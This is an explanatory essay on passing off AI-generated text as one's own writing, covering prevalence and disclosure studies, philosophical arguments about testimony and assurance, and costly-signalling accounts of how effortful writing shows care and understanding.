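# Presenting AI-generated text as one's own writing: when it misleads readers and why people object

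## What does it mean to pass off generated text as one's own?

Passing off generated text as your own means leading readers to believe that you wrote text a computer program produced. Suppose a colleague emails to ask what you think of a plan to move the team's files to a new system. You paste her question into a chatbot and send her its answer under your name, so she believes she is reading your view.

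The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. The model generates a reply to an instruction, or prompt, by repeating that prediction. Help with text was the most common request in the almost one million real ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected, according to the literature review in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026).

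A model can produce a fluent page in seconds, whether or not the person who asked for it has thought about the subject. In *It's rude to show AI output to people*, the software engineer Martsinovich points out that for most of history, writing took more effort than reading. A reader could at least assume that somebody had spent time on the text. He calls this lost assurance "proof-of-thought".

### Degrees of assistance

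"I used AI" can describe very different amounts of help. From least to most:

1. Spelling correction. The program fixes typing errors and leaves the choice of words to the writer.
2. Suggested rewording. The writer has a sentence, asks for a better one, and takes it or refuses it.
3. Tidied dictation. The writer speaks the whole message, and a model removes the false starts and adds punctuation.
4. A draft from detailed notes. The writer supplies the points and the reasons, and the model supplies the sentences.
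5. A draft from a one-line prompt. The model supplies most of the points as well.
6. Output sent unread. The sender does not know what the message says.

When a person gives a model detailed notes, the content still comes from them, but much of it comes from the model when the prompt is a single line. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a study of AI use in students' professional communication, describes how this happens in emails to instructors. A student would normally work out what to ask for and how to frame it before and while drafting. A short prompt such as "ask my professor for an extension" leaves that work to the model, so the student may never decide how much to explain or how sorry to sound.

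In an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues (2024), summarised in the same LinkedIn paper, AI suggestions for single sentences did not improve people's writing. Suggestions for whole paragraphs helped them write better and faster, but also made them feel less ownership of the text.

Few people use AI to the same degree for everything they write. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, and rated each teacher's use of AI for twelve tasks on a four-step scale: no AI, ideas or checking only, a draft that the teacher edits, and near-final output. Nine teachers accepted drafts or near-final output for lesson plans, but eleven did not use AI at all to encourage students or support them emotionally.

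The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lets an LLM proofread his blog and write software documentation, but he writes anything that expresses an opinion or says "I" himself. He also deletes lines from the documentation that explain why he designed something a certain way. These lines can look harmless, but the model made up the reasons, so they describe intentions that nobody had.

### The two elements of passing off

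Researchers use the term AI-mediated communication for any message between people that an AI system has changed, extended or written for the sender. This includes most of the list above. Passing off is narrower. An LLM must have produced most of the wording, and the presentation must imply that the sender wrote it.

The first element excludes spelling correction and tidied dictation. It includes a draft that a model writes from a person's detailed notes, because a reader who admires the phrasing is admiring the model's work, though this may seem harsh to someone who did all the thinking. Using a model's suggested rewording may or may not count, depending on how many sentences the writer replaces. "Mainly" has no exact threshold, and whether later editing can make a model's draft the sender's own is a separate question.

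The second element does not require anyone to state "I wrote this". A signature can imply it, as can the word "I" or the fact that the message answers a question about what the sender thinks. The implication also depends on genre, and is much stronger in a letter of apology than in a weather bulletin. The sender may not intend to deceive anyone, and may sincerely regard the text as his own. In a survey of 7,200 adults reported in The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, 69% said that work belongs to them if they gave the instructions and approved the final version. (The polling company, Use.AI, sells access to AI models and did not publish its sampling method, so the exact figure deserves little weight.) People who believe the work is theirs can still leave a reader with a false idea of who chose the words.

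The clearest cases are private messages. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) describes a box that the artist Olivia Tai set up in a San Francisco park, inviting passers-by to confess an "AI secret". One person had used AI to write a breakup text, and another had used it to write an 80th birthday letter to a girlfriend's grandmother.

Passing off generated text as your own resembles plagiarism, but a different person has grounds to complain. A plagiarist takes credit that belongs to another writer. When a chatbot writes your reply to a colleague, you usually have not taken another writer's credit, unless the model happened to reproduce somebody's text. If anyone has a complaint, it is the colleague, because she formed a belief about you from words you did not choose. That complaint applies even when no other writer has lost credit.

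Passing off generated text is also a separate matter from factual error, although the two often occur together. A text can be accurate in every detail and still be passed off as one's own, and people make plenty of errors without AI. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, checked 100 news articles that detection software had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. They found at least one fabricated or unsupported claim in 41 of the first group and in 5 of the second, but found none in the other 59 apparently generated articles.

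Quoting the text openly removes the second element. Someone who writes "I asked ChatGPT, and this is what it said" is not passing the text off as their own. Martsinovich still finds such messages extremely rude. He says people should relay AI output only if they have thought it through and adopted it as their own, or if the recipient has agreed to receive it. He would happily read a chat log if someone offered it before sending it. His complaint is about the reader's time, which disclosing the source does not address.

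### How common generated text is

Nobody can directly count how often people pass off generated text as their own, but researchers can estimate how much text LLMs generated. They usually use an AI-text detector, software that looks for statistical patterns in word choice and sentence structure. Detectors make mistakes about single texts. For large collections, researchers can check the detector by running it on writing from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and counting the false alarms.

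The firmest figure comes from American newspapers. Russell and colleagues ran 186,507 articles, published on the websites of 1,528 papers between June and September 2025, through a commercial detector called Pangram. It classed 5.2% as generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and generated text, about 9.1% in all. It also flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. That false-positive rate, about 0.1%, is far too low to explain the 9.1%, though the older pieces came from three national papers and the rate might differ for local ones. The figure for mixed articles is less certain, because Pangram cannot show whether a model drafted a passage or polished it. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but a rival detector agreed with it on 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles.

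The rate for opinion pieces matters more here than the overall rate, because readers expect an opinion piece to give the views of the person named in the byline. In the summer of 2025, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, against 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI-generated text. They were mainly by occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives, and almost none were by veteran columnists.

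Estimates for LinkedIn, the professional network, are much higher and vary more. Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, asked users of its browser extension to share the results for posts they scrolled past. These volunteers supplied results for about a million posts on five platforms. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that the detector classified 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated. The share was 30% for shorter posts, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*, compared with 13% of long posts and 3% of short ones on Reddit, where people mostly write under pseudonyms. These are the company's own figures, and its chief executive thinks they are too low because people who install a detector tend to mute authors who post AI text.

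In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used an open model from the same company to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. The model classified 23.16% of them as "AI-generated", but it also wrongly classified 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT that way. If it still mislabels human-written posts at that rate, the true share is about 18%, or more if it also misses some generated posts.

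The same open model gave quite different results on ordinary webpages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used it on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. They counted any page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT did. Yet the old LinkedIn posts in Wu and colleagues' sample averaged 0.39, so a threshold that works for one kind of writing may fail for another. LinkedIn prose may always have read a little like a chatbot's, or the compressed version of the model that Wu and colleagues ran may score text higher.

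The 35% figure also has a weakness, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, and the Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that those pages are not a random selection. Many webpages also name no author, so a generated page does not necessarily present AI text as someone's own writing.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that LLMs wrote up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases in late 2024. The method estimates the mix of human and LLM writing across a whole collection, so it cannot identify which releases contain LLM text. Its false-positive rate on consumer complaints was 1.5%, much lower than these estimates. Much weaker evidence from the US Congress also suggests that LLM use has grown. Czuma (2026), in *The em—dash em—beds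 in Congress*, found that the share of members' press releases containing the kind of dash LLMs favour rose from about 13% in 2021 to 24.8% in 2025. New staff with different writing habits could account for part of that increase.

This kind of research can't access private email, so it relies on surveys. According to MarketingProfs, the email company ZeroBounce surveyed 750 employees and 250 managers. About 24% of the employees said they draft or edit work emails with AI daily or all the time, and 35% had used it to draft a sensitive message. The first question covers both correcting a comma and drafting a whole email, so 24% is only an upper limit on the share of employees who send generated emails every day.

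### How often senders disclose it

Russell and colleagues read 200 of the flagged newspaper articles, each from a different paper, and found some disclosure of AI use in seven. Some of the other 193 may have involved only light editing with AI, which many readers would not expect a writer to mention.

Surveys suggest that keeping quiet about AI use at work is common but not universal. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of employees admitted concealing how they use AI at work, according to HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* adds that two thirds had used AI output in their work without evaluating it. Lichtenberg's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026) describes a smaller American survey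 in which 2,037 workers were asked whether they had passed off AI-generated work as their own. The share who admitted it fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. People may be doing it less, or they may have stopped thinking of it as passing off. WalkMe, the software company that ran the survey, leans towards the second explanation and believes workers have become more comfortable. Both surveys covered AI-generated work in general, including code and images as well as text.

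The most extreme figure comes from scientific papers. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, explicitly disclosed AI use. Many of the others were written without AI, so it would be wrong to conclude that 99.9% concealed it. Still, He and Bu found that AI-assisted writing rose sharply over the same years, and that 70% of the journals they studied had an AI policy, most of which required disclosure.

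Authors disclose AI use far more often when a form includes a question about it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports disclosure statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Some of these statements give readers little information. The same statement, that LLMs had helped to write and polish the manuscript, appeared in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions.

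A signed attestation does not guarantee that a text was written without AI. From 2023, the applicants studied in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) had to attest that they had not used generative AI. The detector GPTZero had flagged virtually no essays in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, but from 2023 on, the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay rose by around 20 percentage points. GPTZero also counts a person's own draft as AI-written if a model rewrote it, so some of these applicants may have written the first draft themselves, though the attestation ruled out AI rewriting too.

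## Why does it matter who wrote a sentence if the words are the same?

Suppose you write a three-sentence reply to the colleague who emailed to ask what you think of moving the team's files. Now suppose a chatbot produces exactly the same three sentences and you paste them in instead. She sees only the text, so it seems that she can learn the same things from either reply, and that it can't matter to her where the words came from.

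It matters who wrote a sentence because the same words can be evidence when one person writes them and not when another does. How much a message should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely the writer was to send it if its claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a friend who has eaten at a new restaurant would write "the fish is excellent" nine times in ten if it was excellent and one time in ten if it was not. Her message multiplies the odds that the fish is excellent by nine. Now suppose someone who has never been there asks a chatbot for a cheerful note about the restaurant. The chatbot would produce the same sentence equally often whether the fish was good or bad, so its note leaves the odds unchanged. A reader who mistakes the chatbot's note for the friend's will be far too confident that the fish is excellent.

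### TsviBT's argument

The best-known case against passing off generated text as one's own is TsviBT's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), published on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Testimony here means a statement that a speaker takes responsibility for and offers so that others can rely on it and question it. TsviBT opens with the question of why authorship matters if two texts are identical, and rejects the idea that "text screens off thought", meaning that once you have the text, knowing about the thinking behind it adds nothing.

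The first premise is that readers want the thinking behind the words. When somebody writes about a problem they have worked on for a month, their word choice, emphasis and order of argument show how they think about it, so a reader can pick up ideas they never spelled out. TsviBT would even like to read text that is literally incorrect, if it comes from a person struggling to say something new, because a reader may still work out what they meant. A model that tidies such a draft can easily replace the odd, half-wrong sentence with a smooth, familiar one.

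The argument also relies on reputation. People can't verify most of what they hear, so they keep track of who is usually right about which subjects. You might trust one friend about mathematics and another about how to handle an upset relative. This works only if speakers accept that their mistakes will count against them. Someone who answers a correction with "oh, that was just the chatbot" is trying to avoid responsibility for a claim they presented as their own.

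TsviBT's third premise is that a speaker can answer questions and revise. A reader can ask for an example, or ask which alternatives the writer rejected, and may hear back months later that the writer has changed their mind. A group can also trace a claim to its source by asking questions. In one of the essay's examples, David concludes that people should ostracise Alice, because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has one witness, not two. He can discover this by asking them, but he can't question the people behind a generated paragraph that blends the claims of thousands and names none of them.

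TsviBT claims that LLM text, as of 2025, has no thinking of the relevant kind behind it. On this view, people should not share it as if someone wrote it, and readers would be unwise to read it that way.

These premises do not all count equally against the practice. If you send a text under your own name, your reputation is at stake whoever chose the words, and if you know the subject well, you can answer questions about it. The premises about reputation and questioning therefore count against just those senders who have not understood or accepted what they send. Only the premise about visible thinking also applies to a sender who has checked every line. TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the model's text.

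TsviBT also argues that there is seldom a good reason to post generated text at all. If it contains something surprising, either you haven't investigated and don't know whether it is true, or you have and could write something better yourself. If nothing in it is surprising, it is hard to see why anyone should read it. The argument is weak where it assumes that people who have investigated could write something better. Finding something out and explaining it clearly are different skills, and a careful researcher working in a second language may be much better at the first.

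### Telling as giving an assurance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the standard account, on which a person testifies by saying, telling or asserting something, and so represents it as true. Since long before chatbots existed, philosophers have disagreed about why this should give a listener a reason to believe it.

One answer treats the statement as evidence, as in the restaurant example. Your friend says the fish is excellent, so she probably believes it, and she is usually right about fish. The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that this answer is incomplete, because a speaker who openly tells you something also takes responsibility for its truth, which makes her words a reason for you to believe it. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

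In his review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter Graham uses an example to show how being told something differs from inferring it. If you see him get up from the couch and head for the fridge, plainly to get another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it. If he tells you there is beer in the fridge, he has also given you his word. If the fridge turns out to be empty, you can complain to him only if he told you there was beer, because otherwise you drew the wrong conclusion yourself.

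The companion paper by Moran (2005), *Problems of Sincerity*, starts with the ancient philosopher Plotinus, who imagined bodiless souls that had no need of speech because each could see directly what the others had in mind. Moran thinks these souls would be missing something. Mind-reading would be better than conversation if words mattered only as signs of what people believe, but he thinks they do more than that. For example, even if you can see from a man's face that he is sorry for what he did, you may still want him to apologise, because in apologising he owns up to his remorse and addresses it to you. Factual claims work in a similar way. If you infer a belief from somebody's behaviour, you have to work out alone what it means and whether it is justified, whereas a person who asserts it to you has agreed to help with both.

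Hinchman (2005) similarly argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that a speaker who tells you something means to entitle you to believe it, and that this entitlement comes from your understanding of what she is doing rather than from evidence that she is right.

Graham agrees that people sometimes give assurances of this kind, but he doubts that telling always involves one. Small children tell us where their toys are without committing themselves to justifying what they say. Graham also rejects one of Moran's main arguments against the evidence account. Moran argues that a cigarette butt in an ashtray loses its value as evidence once you learn that somebody left it there to make you believe something. Speakers always intend to influence their listeners, so if speech were merely evidence, we should distrust all of it. Graham replies that it depends on why the person left the evidence, because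 evidence arranged for your benefit could be perfectly good.

If you paste in an answer you haven't thought about, your colleague has reason to complain whichever view is right. She learns little about what you believe, and you seem to be vouching for claims you never considered.

The assurance view can apply to forum posts, even though they have no single addressee. Moran holds that people who overhear an assurance get the same reason to believe it as the person addressed. Graham compares this to speed limits. Only the police can punish a speeding driver, but other drivers can count on the threat of punishment to keep most cars near the limit. Similarly, a silent reader can rely on a post because somebody else could demand that its author defend it.

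People have to recognise that someone is giving an assurance before they can accept it. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, an essay in a student philosophy journal, makes this point against Moran, arguing that listeners need evidence to interpret what a speaker is doing. In an email, most of that evidence is a name at the bottom and the word "I", which look the same even when the sender has not read the message.

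Moran's view does not support all of TsviBT's conclusions, however. Moran cares that a person takes responsibility for a claim, and people can do that in words they did not compose. Couples who repeat a standard set of wedding vows make real promises. Similarly, you could read a generated sentence, decide that you believe it, and vouch for it. The assurance view gives grounds to object to a sender who can't or won't defend the text, but not to getting the wording from a machine in general.

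### The counterexample and the veterans

If the origin of a text matters because readers rely on the person behind it, it should matter less when they don't need to. A commenter on TsviBT's essay tested this with two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from the poster's interviews with Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. The commenter thought that if an LLM turned out to have produced both posts, the accounts would lose all their value but the number would lose none.

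The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. By November 2026, Barina's project, *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, had checked every starting number below about 2⁷¹, which has 22 digits, without finding an exception.

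A reader who came across a 2,000-digit exception would not have to trust the person who posted it. They could apply the rule until the sequence returned to a number it had already visited without passing through 1, which would prove that it loops forever. (A sequence that kept growing would also disprove the conjecture, but nobody could establish that just by running it, so the commenter must have a loop in mind.) The number's size is no great obstacle, since Elsenhans describes an algorithm that can test numbers with a billion digits on a standard PC.

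Something very similar happened in July 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that he posted the formula on social media. The conjecture, which reached its current form in 1939, is about functions that use polynomial formulas to move points in space. Roughly, it is that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, the function can't send two different points to the same place. Readers can check that Alpöge's formula sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0) and, with more algebra, that its determinant is −2 everywhere. Alpöge thanked the model in his post. If he had claimed to have found the formula unaided, he would have taken credit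 he did not deserve, but the conjecture would still be false.

Some mathematicians still wanted more. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one can check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". This resembles TsviBT's wish to see the thinking behind a text. But Mathew wanted an explanation, and a human author who had found the formula by trying millions of candidates would not have supplied one either.

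*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that an AI system should be able to assert or deny something, on any subject, only if it can present grounds that an auditor could check and the public could contest. Otherwise it would have to return "Undetermined". A counterexample in mathematics easily meets this standard because it is itself proof that a claim is false.

The veterans' accounts come with no proof of that kind. Readers can't go back to an afternoon in 1968 to check what happened, and often no other record of it exists. The accounts are valuable because a man was there, remembers it, and is willing to say so. If a model invented an account that happened to match a real event, the account would still be worthless as evidence, because the event had no part in producing it.

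Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes a similar test for when an LLM's statements about its own mind can count as evidence. It has two conditions, reference and causation. Roughly, the words have to be about the state they seem to describe, and that state has to have helped cause them. LLMs easily produce first-person text that fails this test. For example, when asked to write a diary from their own point of view, they often describe a human lifestyle. A generated war memoir fails in the same way, even if every reader finds it convincing. The commenter also argues that the loss of value doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell the text was generated.

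Most posts fall between these extremes. The commenter had in mind a LessWrong post by a user called Buck, who had said that he generated it with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited it substantially. Most of the post was argument, which readers could judge for themselves, but it also said that being online unsupervised as a teenager had been good for him, and for that readers had only his word. Buck then published the draft he had written before using the model, which contained the same remark word for word. The testimony was therefore genuine, but a reader of the finished post could not have known that.

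Small phrases can raise the same problem. In a discussion of LessWrong's rules on AI text, one defender of the rules pointed to phrases like "I was surprised by" and "felt off to me". These describe the writer's own reactions, so if a model adds one because it suits the paragraph, the post describes a reaction that nobody had.

### Text about the world, and unreliable people

One natural objection is that most writing is about the world, not the writer. Someone who looks up how to rotate crops wants to learn about crops, not the author's inner life. Moran concedes much of this. When someone guides you through a proof, he says, the steps should convince you whether or not the guide believes them. In a formal debate, nobody needs to assume that the speakers hold the views they defend. A student in an exam can correctly explain a lecturer's account of the American Civil War while privately doubting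 it, without misleading anyone.

In all these cases, the listener does not rely on the speaker's belief. With crop rotation, whether the reader relies on the writer's belief depends on whether she can check the answer. A farmer with long experience can test it against what she knows. A beginner can't, so she needs to know whether it came from someone who would have admitted ignorance. TsviBT observes that people asked about a specialised subject usually say they don't know, whereas LLMs, at least in 2025 and in reproductive biology, routinely gave misleading or outdated summaries. Better models reduce that risk, but the beginner still can't tell from this which kind of source she is reading.

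People are unreliable too. They repeat rumours and misremember things, and many post claims they have never checked. TsviBT admits to sharing the news that somebody had decoded the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script, and then learning that somebody announces this every month or so. A good model may well be more accurate than the average person on a forum, and a reader who only wants the right answer may do better to ask the model.

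Even an accurate text can mislead readers about the person who sent it, because they also use it to judge that person. Suppose Alice answers seven in ten questions correctly without help, and a model answers nine in ten correctly. If she posts the model's answers as her own, her readers get better answers, but they will trust her too much the next time she has to give a quick opinion in a meeting. If the model is less reliable than Alice, they will ignore her when they should listen.

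Another objection is that models learn from human testimony, so their output may be second-hand testimony. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the products of people's testimony but not anyone's standing to testify. It predicts that training will preserve general patterns in how people write about a subject more consistently than it preserves who said what or what counted against those claims.

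### What if LLMs have minds?

The most disputed premise in TsviBT's essay is that LLM text has no mind of the relevant kind behind it. TsviBT describes a generated sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Several commenters thought this plainly wrong. One pointed out that GPT-5, given a hard enough scientific task, writes code, notices its own errors and corrects them. TsviBT replied that the essay was about the sort of investigation that leads to new and interesting concepts. In TsviBT's view, models may well have the mental states needed for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but they lack the deeper processes that create concepts.

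A model found the Jacobian counterexample, a formula mathematicians had lacked for decades, which makes it hard to maintain that models do not investigate in the ordinary sense of the word. This does not refute the narrower claim about concepts, because finding a formula is different from inventing an idea. Others deny that models' outputs are assertions at all. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* discusses the philosopher Ruyant's view that they are props in a game of make-believe.

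You don't have to settle this question to decide whether to paste a chatbot's answer into an email. As another commenter on the essay put it, generated text "is not your testimony", whether or not it is testimony at all. If the model has a mind, the text may express what the model thinks, but it doesn't express what you think, and you are the person your colleague asked. The same would be true if you had copied the answer from another person, who clearly does have a mind.

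LessWrong's moderators used this reasoning in March 2026, when they based a new policy on the essay. Their announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, states that the norm does not depend on being sure that LLMs lack minds, because it is enough that someone else produced the text. In its example, a reader asks a poster why they are so confident about a claim. The poster rereads the sentence and has to admit that they didn't write it and aren't that confident.

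If anything, the case for naming a model would be stronger if it had a mind. A reader who took the model's testimony seriously would want to know which text it wrote, so they could track its reliability separately from yours.

### Vouching that a text is worth reading

Raemon, another LessWrong moderator, broadly accepts the testimony argument, but in a comment on the announcement he writes that he is less worried about false "I" statements than about the "implicit vouching" in a post. He says that by publishing a post, you suggest that each statement in it is interesting and contributes something to a wider conversation, whether or not it is your own opinion.

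TsviBT's essay makes the same point in passing when it sums up what a speaker conveys by an assertion as "this is a good thing for me to say right now". Raemon's version applies to texts that the veterans example doesn't cover. A generated summary of the history of crop rotation might contain no first-person claims and no errors, but if you post it to a forum, people will still assume you thought it deserved their attention. When such a summary took an afternoon to write, your effort gave them some reason for that assumption.

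Vouching for a text is easier to do honestly than giving testimony about yourself, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text. People vouch for articles by strangers whenever they recommend a link. Someone who reads a generated summary closely and decides that every paragraph is worth a reader's time can honestly vouch for it. But however closely they read a generated text, they can't honestly present an invented memory in it as their own. They also can't honestly vouch for a text they have only skimmed, even if every sentence in it is true.

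## How does writing show effort and understanding?

The effort behind a forum post suggests that its writer thought it worth reading, and a good post also suggests that the writer understands the subject. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) call this kind of evidence mental proof, an observable act that certifies something other people can't observe, such as what a person knows, values or intends.

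People often believe each other without proof. If you ask a friend whether she is free on Friday, you believe her answer because she has no reason to lie. Economists call statements that take no money or effort to make "cheap talk", and it works well until the speaker stands to gain from lying. A job applicant will say "I really want this job" whether or not it is true. Reputation, social norms and the law keep many people honest even then, but they give little protection against strangers or claims that nobody can check, such as "I care about you". In these cases, people look for something a liar would not bother to do or could not do.

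### Costly signals and proofs of knowledge

A costly signal of some quality is an act that would not be worth the effort or expense to someone who lacked that quality. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why people take degrees in subjects they will probably never use. If able students find the degree much easier, employers can infer that a graduate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar theory about animals around the same time. Gazelles often leap high into the air when wild dogs are near. Leaping uses energy they need for running, which a weak gazelle can't spare, and the dogs are more likely to chase the ones that leap less.

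In the degree example, the signal works because a degree is harder for some people to earn than for others. A signal can also work because some people want the result more than others. Two people may find a ten-hour train journey equally tiring, but only the one who badly wants to see you will make it.

A proof of knowledge is a performance that would be very hard to give without that knowledge. Wojtowicz and DeDeo take the term from cryptography, where researchers study how one party can convince another that it knows a secret while revealing little else. A good procedure must always pass people who have the knowledge and almost never pass people who lack it. In a looser, everyday version, a plumber shows that she understands boilers by finding the fault in a broken one, rather than just saying that she understands them.

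The cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff pointed out in 1985 that a proof is easier to give in conversation, because a written one has to "answer in advance all possible questions". Similarly, an essay or report can show that the writer understood the points it covers, but a reader who wonders about another point has to ask the writer.

Writing could serve as proof of both effort and understanding because it required thinking, which takes effort and which people can't buy more capacity for. Someone who spends an hour thinking about your letter can't spend that hour thinking about anything else. A language model can produce text that used to require this thinking, so the text alone no longer proves that the writer did it.

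### What an apology has to show

Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the example of a sincere apology. Suppose a friend promised to collect you from hospital and didn't turn up. He wants you to forgive him, but he has just given you good evidence that he may let you down again. He now needs to give you evidence that he won't, when you have little reason to believe what he says.

In *On Apology*, Aaron Lazare says that an effective apology requires the offender to identify who wronged whom, acknowledge in detail what happened, recognise the harm, and accept that he broke a rule of decent behaviour. For example, a friend who left you waiting might write that he had promised to be there at four, that you sat in the lobby in pain for two hours, and that you had turned down your sister's offer of a lift because you were counting on him.

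He could hardly have written this letter without understanding what the afternoon was like for you. Thinking it through also took time and was probably unpleasant, and he would be unlikely to do that for a friendship he didn't value.

An apology needs to show both effort and understanding. Take a man who turned up late and hurt someone by not ringing. If he writes four heartfelt pages about being bad at timekeeping, he has made an effort but could easily do the same thing again, because he hasn't understood what hurt. One accurate line sent from a bar would show that he knows exactly what he did, but he may not care enough to change.

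If he uses a chatbot, the details about the lobby and your sister still show that he remembers, because the chatbot can't know about them unless he mentions them. But it can easily work out why two hours alone in pain would make someone feel abandoned, which is what you most need him to have worked out himself. The chatbot also saves him nearly all the effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think this is why many people don't regard a chatbot's apology as an apology, and experiments with recipients broadly support them.

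### What happens when writing gets cheaper

A careful apology shows that its sender cares if only caring people find it worth writing. Suppose that writing one takes a caring sender 4 units of effort and an indifferent sender 12, because he has given the matter no thought and finds it tedious to start. Forgiveness is worth 10 units to either of them. The caring sender gains 6 by writing, while the indifferent one would lose 2, so only caring people write. Before any letter arrives, the reader thinks that 60% of people in this position care. Afterward, she can be sure whether this person does by whether he sent one.

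Now suppose AI cuts the effort of writing to 1 for both caring and indifferent senders. Each gains 9 by writing, so everyone writes, and a reader who receives a letter still thinks there is a 60% chance that the sender cares. Out of 100 offenders, she used to hear only from the 60 who cared, but now she hears from all 100 and can't tell which 40 are indifferent. The caring senders can no longer stand out by writing, even if they mean every word. A letter may also stop being enough for her to forgive someone, in which case writing isn't worth even an effort of 1. A reader who has never heard of chatbots does worse, because she believes all 100 and is wrong about 40 of them.

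AI might instead halve the effort for both senders, to 2 for a caring one and 6 for an indifferent one. If forgiveness is worth 5, the caring sender gains 3 by writing and the indifferent one would lose 1, so only the caring one writes. If it is worth 10, they gain 8 and 4, and both write. The letter is informative only when the reward lies between the two effort levels, so AI would shift the informative range from between 4 and 12 to between 2 and 6. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue more generally that even if AI leaves some difference in effort, it limits how much can depend on the signal. For example, a letter that takes half the effort might still be enough to earn forgiveness for a forgotten lunch, but not for an affair.

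The signal is more fragile when people differ only in how much they want the result. Suppose an apology letter takes everyone 4 units of effort, and forgiveness is worth 10 units to a caring sender and 3 to an indifferent one. Only the caring sender writes. If the letter takes less than 3 units, both write, and the letter no longer shows which sender cares.

The effort that writing takes also affects what readers infer about groups. If fifty residents each send a councillor a detailed letter against a new road, she can reasonably conclude that many more people feel the same way. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect readers to discount even sincere letters once everybody knows that such letters take no effort to produce.

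Real senders are more varied than the two types in the example. Some indifferent people have always written good apologies, out of habit or because they enjoy writing, and some caring people have never managed to write one. The example shows the direction in which a reader's beliefs should change when writing becomes easier, but estimating the size of that change requires data.

### Why readers persist with a difficult passage

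Readers also rely on the writer's effort when they decide how hard to work at understanding a text. The computer company Oxide published its guidance to employees on LLMs as RFD ("request for discussion") 576, which Willison (2025) credits to the engineer Bryan Cantrill. Like Martsinovich, Cantrill starts from the point that writing used to take more effort. He thinks this effort supports a kind of social contract, in which a reader who struggles with an idea can presume that the writer understood it, so working to make sense of it is "the least a reader can do".

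Suppose you get stuck on a paragraph in a colleague's plan for a new database. Either you have missed something or the paragraph makes no sense. If your colleague had to work the idea out before she could write it down, it's much more likely that you have missed something, and another twenty minutes of reading will probably help. You no longer have that reason to keep reading if she pasted in a model's answer after a quick glance.

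Cantrill thinks readers are lucky if the generated text is obviously wrong, because they can throw it away. In the worse case, they try to make sense of text that never had a coherent meaning. The wasted time is reason enough to object, and readers may also conclude that they are not clever enough to follow the text.

It was never very safe to presume that the writer of a difficult text understood it. People could always write obscurely about things they only half understood, and plenty of students have used long words to hide gaps in their knowledge. The argument also has to change as models improve. A strong model's difficult paragraph may be sound, so the twenty minutes you spend on it may teach you something about databases. But you would still be wrong to think the colleague who sent it could explain it, and you might find that out only when the database fails and you ask her for help.

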